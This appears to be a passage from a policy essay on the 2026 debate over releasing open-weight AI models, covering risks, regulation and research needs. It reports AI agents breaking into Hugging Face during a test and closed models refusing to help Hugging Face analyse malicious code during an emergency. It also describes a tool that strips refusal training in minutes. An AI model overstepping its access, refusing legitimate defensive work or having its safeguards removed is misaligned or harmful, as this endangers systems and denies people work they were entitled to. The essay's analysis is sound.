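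Openness helps people whom the large companies don't serve well. Foerster says that some companies give special access to researchers who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. The introduction to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone, even without a signal. A model that small isn't among the most capable, so this benefit doesn't depend on publishing those.

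The strongest recent example comes from the July 2026 attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. According to Hall, the commercial American models that Hugging Face first used to investigate refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it turned to a Chinese open-weight model. CBS News reports that the closed models had mistaken the investigation for an attempted attack.

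In this real emergency, the open model was useful because its owner couldn't refuse Hugging Face access. The incident is weaker evidence that every capable model should be open, because a closed model with fewer restrictions for approved defenders might have worked equally well. Hugging Face would, however, have needed that approval before the attack or very soon after it.

### Altered models without safeguards

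Opponents of unrestricted release can point to thousands of open models that people have modified to stop refusing requests. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, carried by WXXI News, found more than 6,000 on Hugging Face under one common label, up from about 600 in 2024. CBS News later found more than 8,000.

Removing refusals has also become easy. Reporters for a Financial Times investigation, republished in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, used a free program to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The program's creator said people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

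Those last figures are his own. The download count may overstate the number of users, since one user or automated system may download the same model many times. The listings may also include several copies of one model. Even a tenth of the reported downloads would be more than a million.

The figures show that people can remove refusal training once the weights are public, but not how much harm follows. Removing refusals doesn't teach a model anything new, so a model that knows little about weapons remains of little use to someone who wants to build a weapon. Police and security researchers also have legitimate uses for models that don't refuse. WXXI News could cite only anecdotes of misuse, including a claim in a pro-ISIS chat room that someone had used an uncensored model to research explosives. Better evidence is hard to collect because nobody can monitor these models centrally.

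### How far open models are behind

Altered models become more dangerous as open models catch up with closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag at about four months, according to Mozilla. Mozilla made its own estimate from measurements by METR, which rates models by how long a task they can complete, in human working time. It found a lag of about 4.4 months. Since the task length for closed models doubled every 5.5 months, they can complete tasks about

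2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74 times

as long as the best open models can. Hugging Face gives a range of two to five months, according to a headline on AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*. Mozilla and Hugging Face both favour open models, but their estimates agree with Epoch's.

Mozilla estimates that the task length for open models doubled faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in less than a year, but the trend is too short to be a good basis for that forecast. Older estimates also used different methods, so some of the fall in the lag from the 6 to 12 months that Casper and colleagues cite may not be real progress.

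A short lag matters because the most capable closed models have become good at finding security flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations early access so that they could prepare. If an open model gained the same skill four months later, defenders would have had only those four months to repair their systems. However, no one can predict from an average lag on general tests when open models will match a particular skill.

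Supporters of openness draw a different conclusion from the same lag. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers is unlikely to stop malicious people elsewhere from obtaining comparable models. This is a good argument against one country acting alone, but a weaker one against a rule that all the leading developers, including the Chinese ones, would follow.

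### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

The argument became a political dispute in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. The open-weight model performed nearly as well as the best American models and cost much less. The Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

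On 24 July, a group of companies published Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. More than 70 companies had signed within days, and more than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August, including Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Meta. The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argue that defenders need models as capable as those of attackers. They also point out that closed models can fail in ways outsiders don't see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

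Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in an Anthropic post on 27 July. He wrote that his company had never called for a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals. He called instead for stricter controls on chip exports, a crackdown on large-scale copying of American models through their outputs, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

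Amodei disputes the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that someone with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a biological weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. The letter relies on the history of open-source software, where having more people examine the code has often improved security. That comparison is incomplete because someone who fixes a fault in a published model can't make other people replace their copies, and attackers have good reason to keep the old one.

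Neither side offers measurements that settle the question, and both have a commercial interest in it. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Anthropic sells access to closed models. Both oppose a ban and value testing, but they disagree over whether a developer should have to show that a capable model is safe enough before publishing it.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which the British government commissioned and Yoshua Bengio led, takes no clear position on whether to release weights. As Tse and colleagues note, it finds that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk. But it also finds that it is still hard to make safeguards survive retraining. According to WXXI News, the report recommends that developers test for harm before release and says that hosting sites can limit access to models made for harmful purposes. It also warns that once weights are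 public, legitimate and harmful uses can be hard to tell apart.

### Decisions by December 2026

Mozilla reported in September that the United States had debated a ban and decided against it. NDTV's opinion article *The Great AI Rift* says that a White House framework for reviewing advanced models before release reportedly covers only the most powerful closed models. If so, it excludes open-weight models, which developers can't withdraw once they are released.

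By contrast, the European Union's code of practice for its AI Act requires developers to test even openly licensed models if they pose a systemic risk, and to report serious incidents, according to Tse and colleagues. Someone who changes such a model enough can take on a developer's duties. It is unclear who is responsible when an unidentified person modifies a model to cause harm.

Companies have kept releasing open models. Meta, whose main model had been closed since April, published the weights of Muse Glimmer in August and promised to do the same for Muse Spark. Amazon presented its first open-weight model in December, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup*. Anthropic has not changed its view. Its head of international business, Guillaume Princen, said in the autumn that open models carry "more risk by definition", as quoted in Cybernews' *Open-weight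 AI models test cybersecurity defenses*.

### Which safety experiments need the largest open models

Even if research needs open weights, it doesn't necessarily need the weights of the most capable models. Much of the work on refusals, hidden quirks and pretraining data used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, which are already public and which nobody proposes to ban.

| Research question | Models used so far | Would larger open models help? |
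|---|---|---|
| How harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals | Mostly 1 to 8 billion parameters | Somewhat, but repeated runs matter more |
| How pretraining data affects knowledge | Up to 7 billion, trained from scratch | Hardly, because the published model has already learned the material |
| Whether tools can find a hidden behaviour | 1 to 70 billion | Yes, for behaviour that requires planning |
| Why training on insecure code makes a model hostile | 0.5 to 671 billion | Yes, because most small models show little of the effect |
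| How dangerous a new model could become | The new model itself | No, because the test has to come before release |

Larger models are most useful for studying behaviour that small ones can't show, such as competent deception over many steps. Few groups can afford this work, however. Running Inkling at full precision takes at least 2 TB of graphics memory, according to Thinking Machines. Fully fine-tuning it, at the usual 16 bytes per parameter, would take

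975 billion × 16 bytes = 15.6 TB

or the memory of 195 GPUs with 80 GB each. LoRA needs much less, but the frozen weights still have to fit. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) describes a compressed version that runs on a single high-end GPU with at least 180 GB of memory, which some universities could manage. For poorer groups, small open models are worth more than large ones they cannot run.

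Developers could instead give approved researchers supervised access to a closed model's weights, as Thinking Machines suggests. This would serve much interpretability research without exposing the public to the model. But the developer would decide who gets access and could withdraw it, so the arrangement is less suited to research that might embarrass the developer.

The argument about marginal risk also applies to research benefits. If Inkling adds little danger because similar models are already public, it also adds little for researchers who only need a large open model. Its main scientific value may be as another model family, since results found on Qwen models often don't hold on Llama models. Even that value is limited because, according to Axios, Thinking Machines trained Inkling partly on data generated by other open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.
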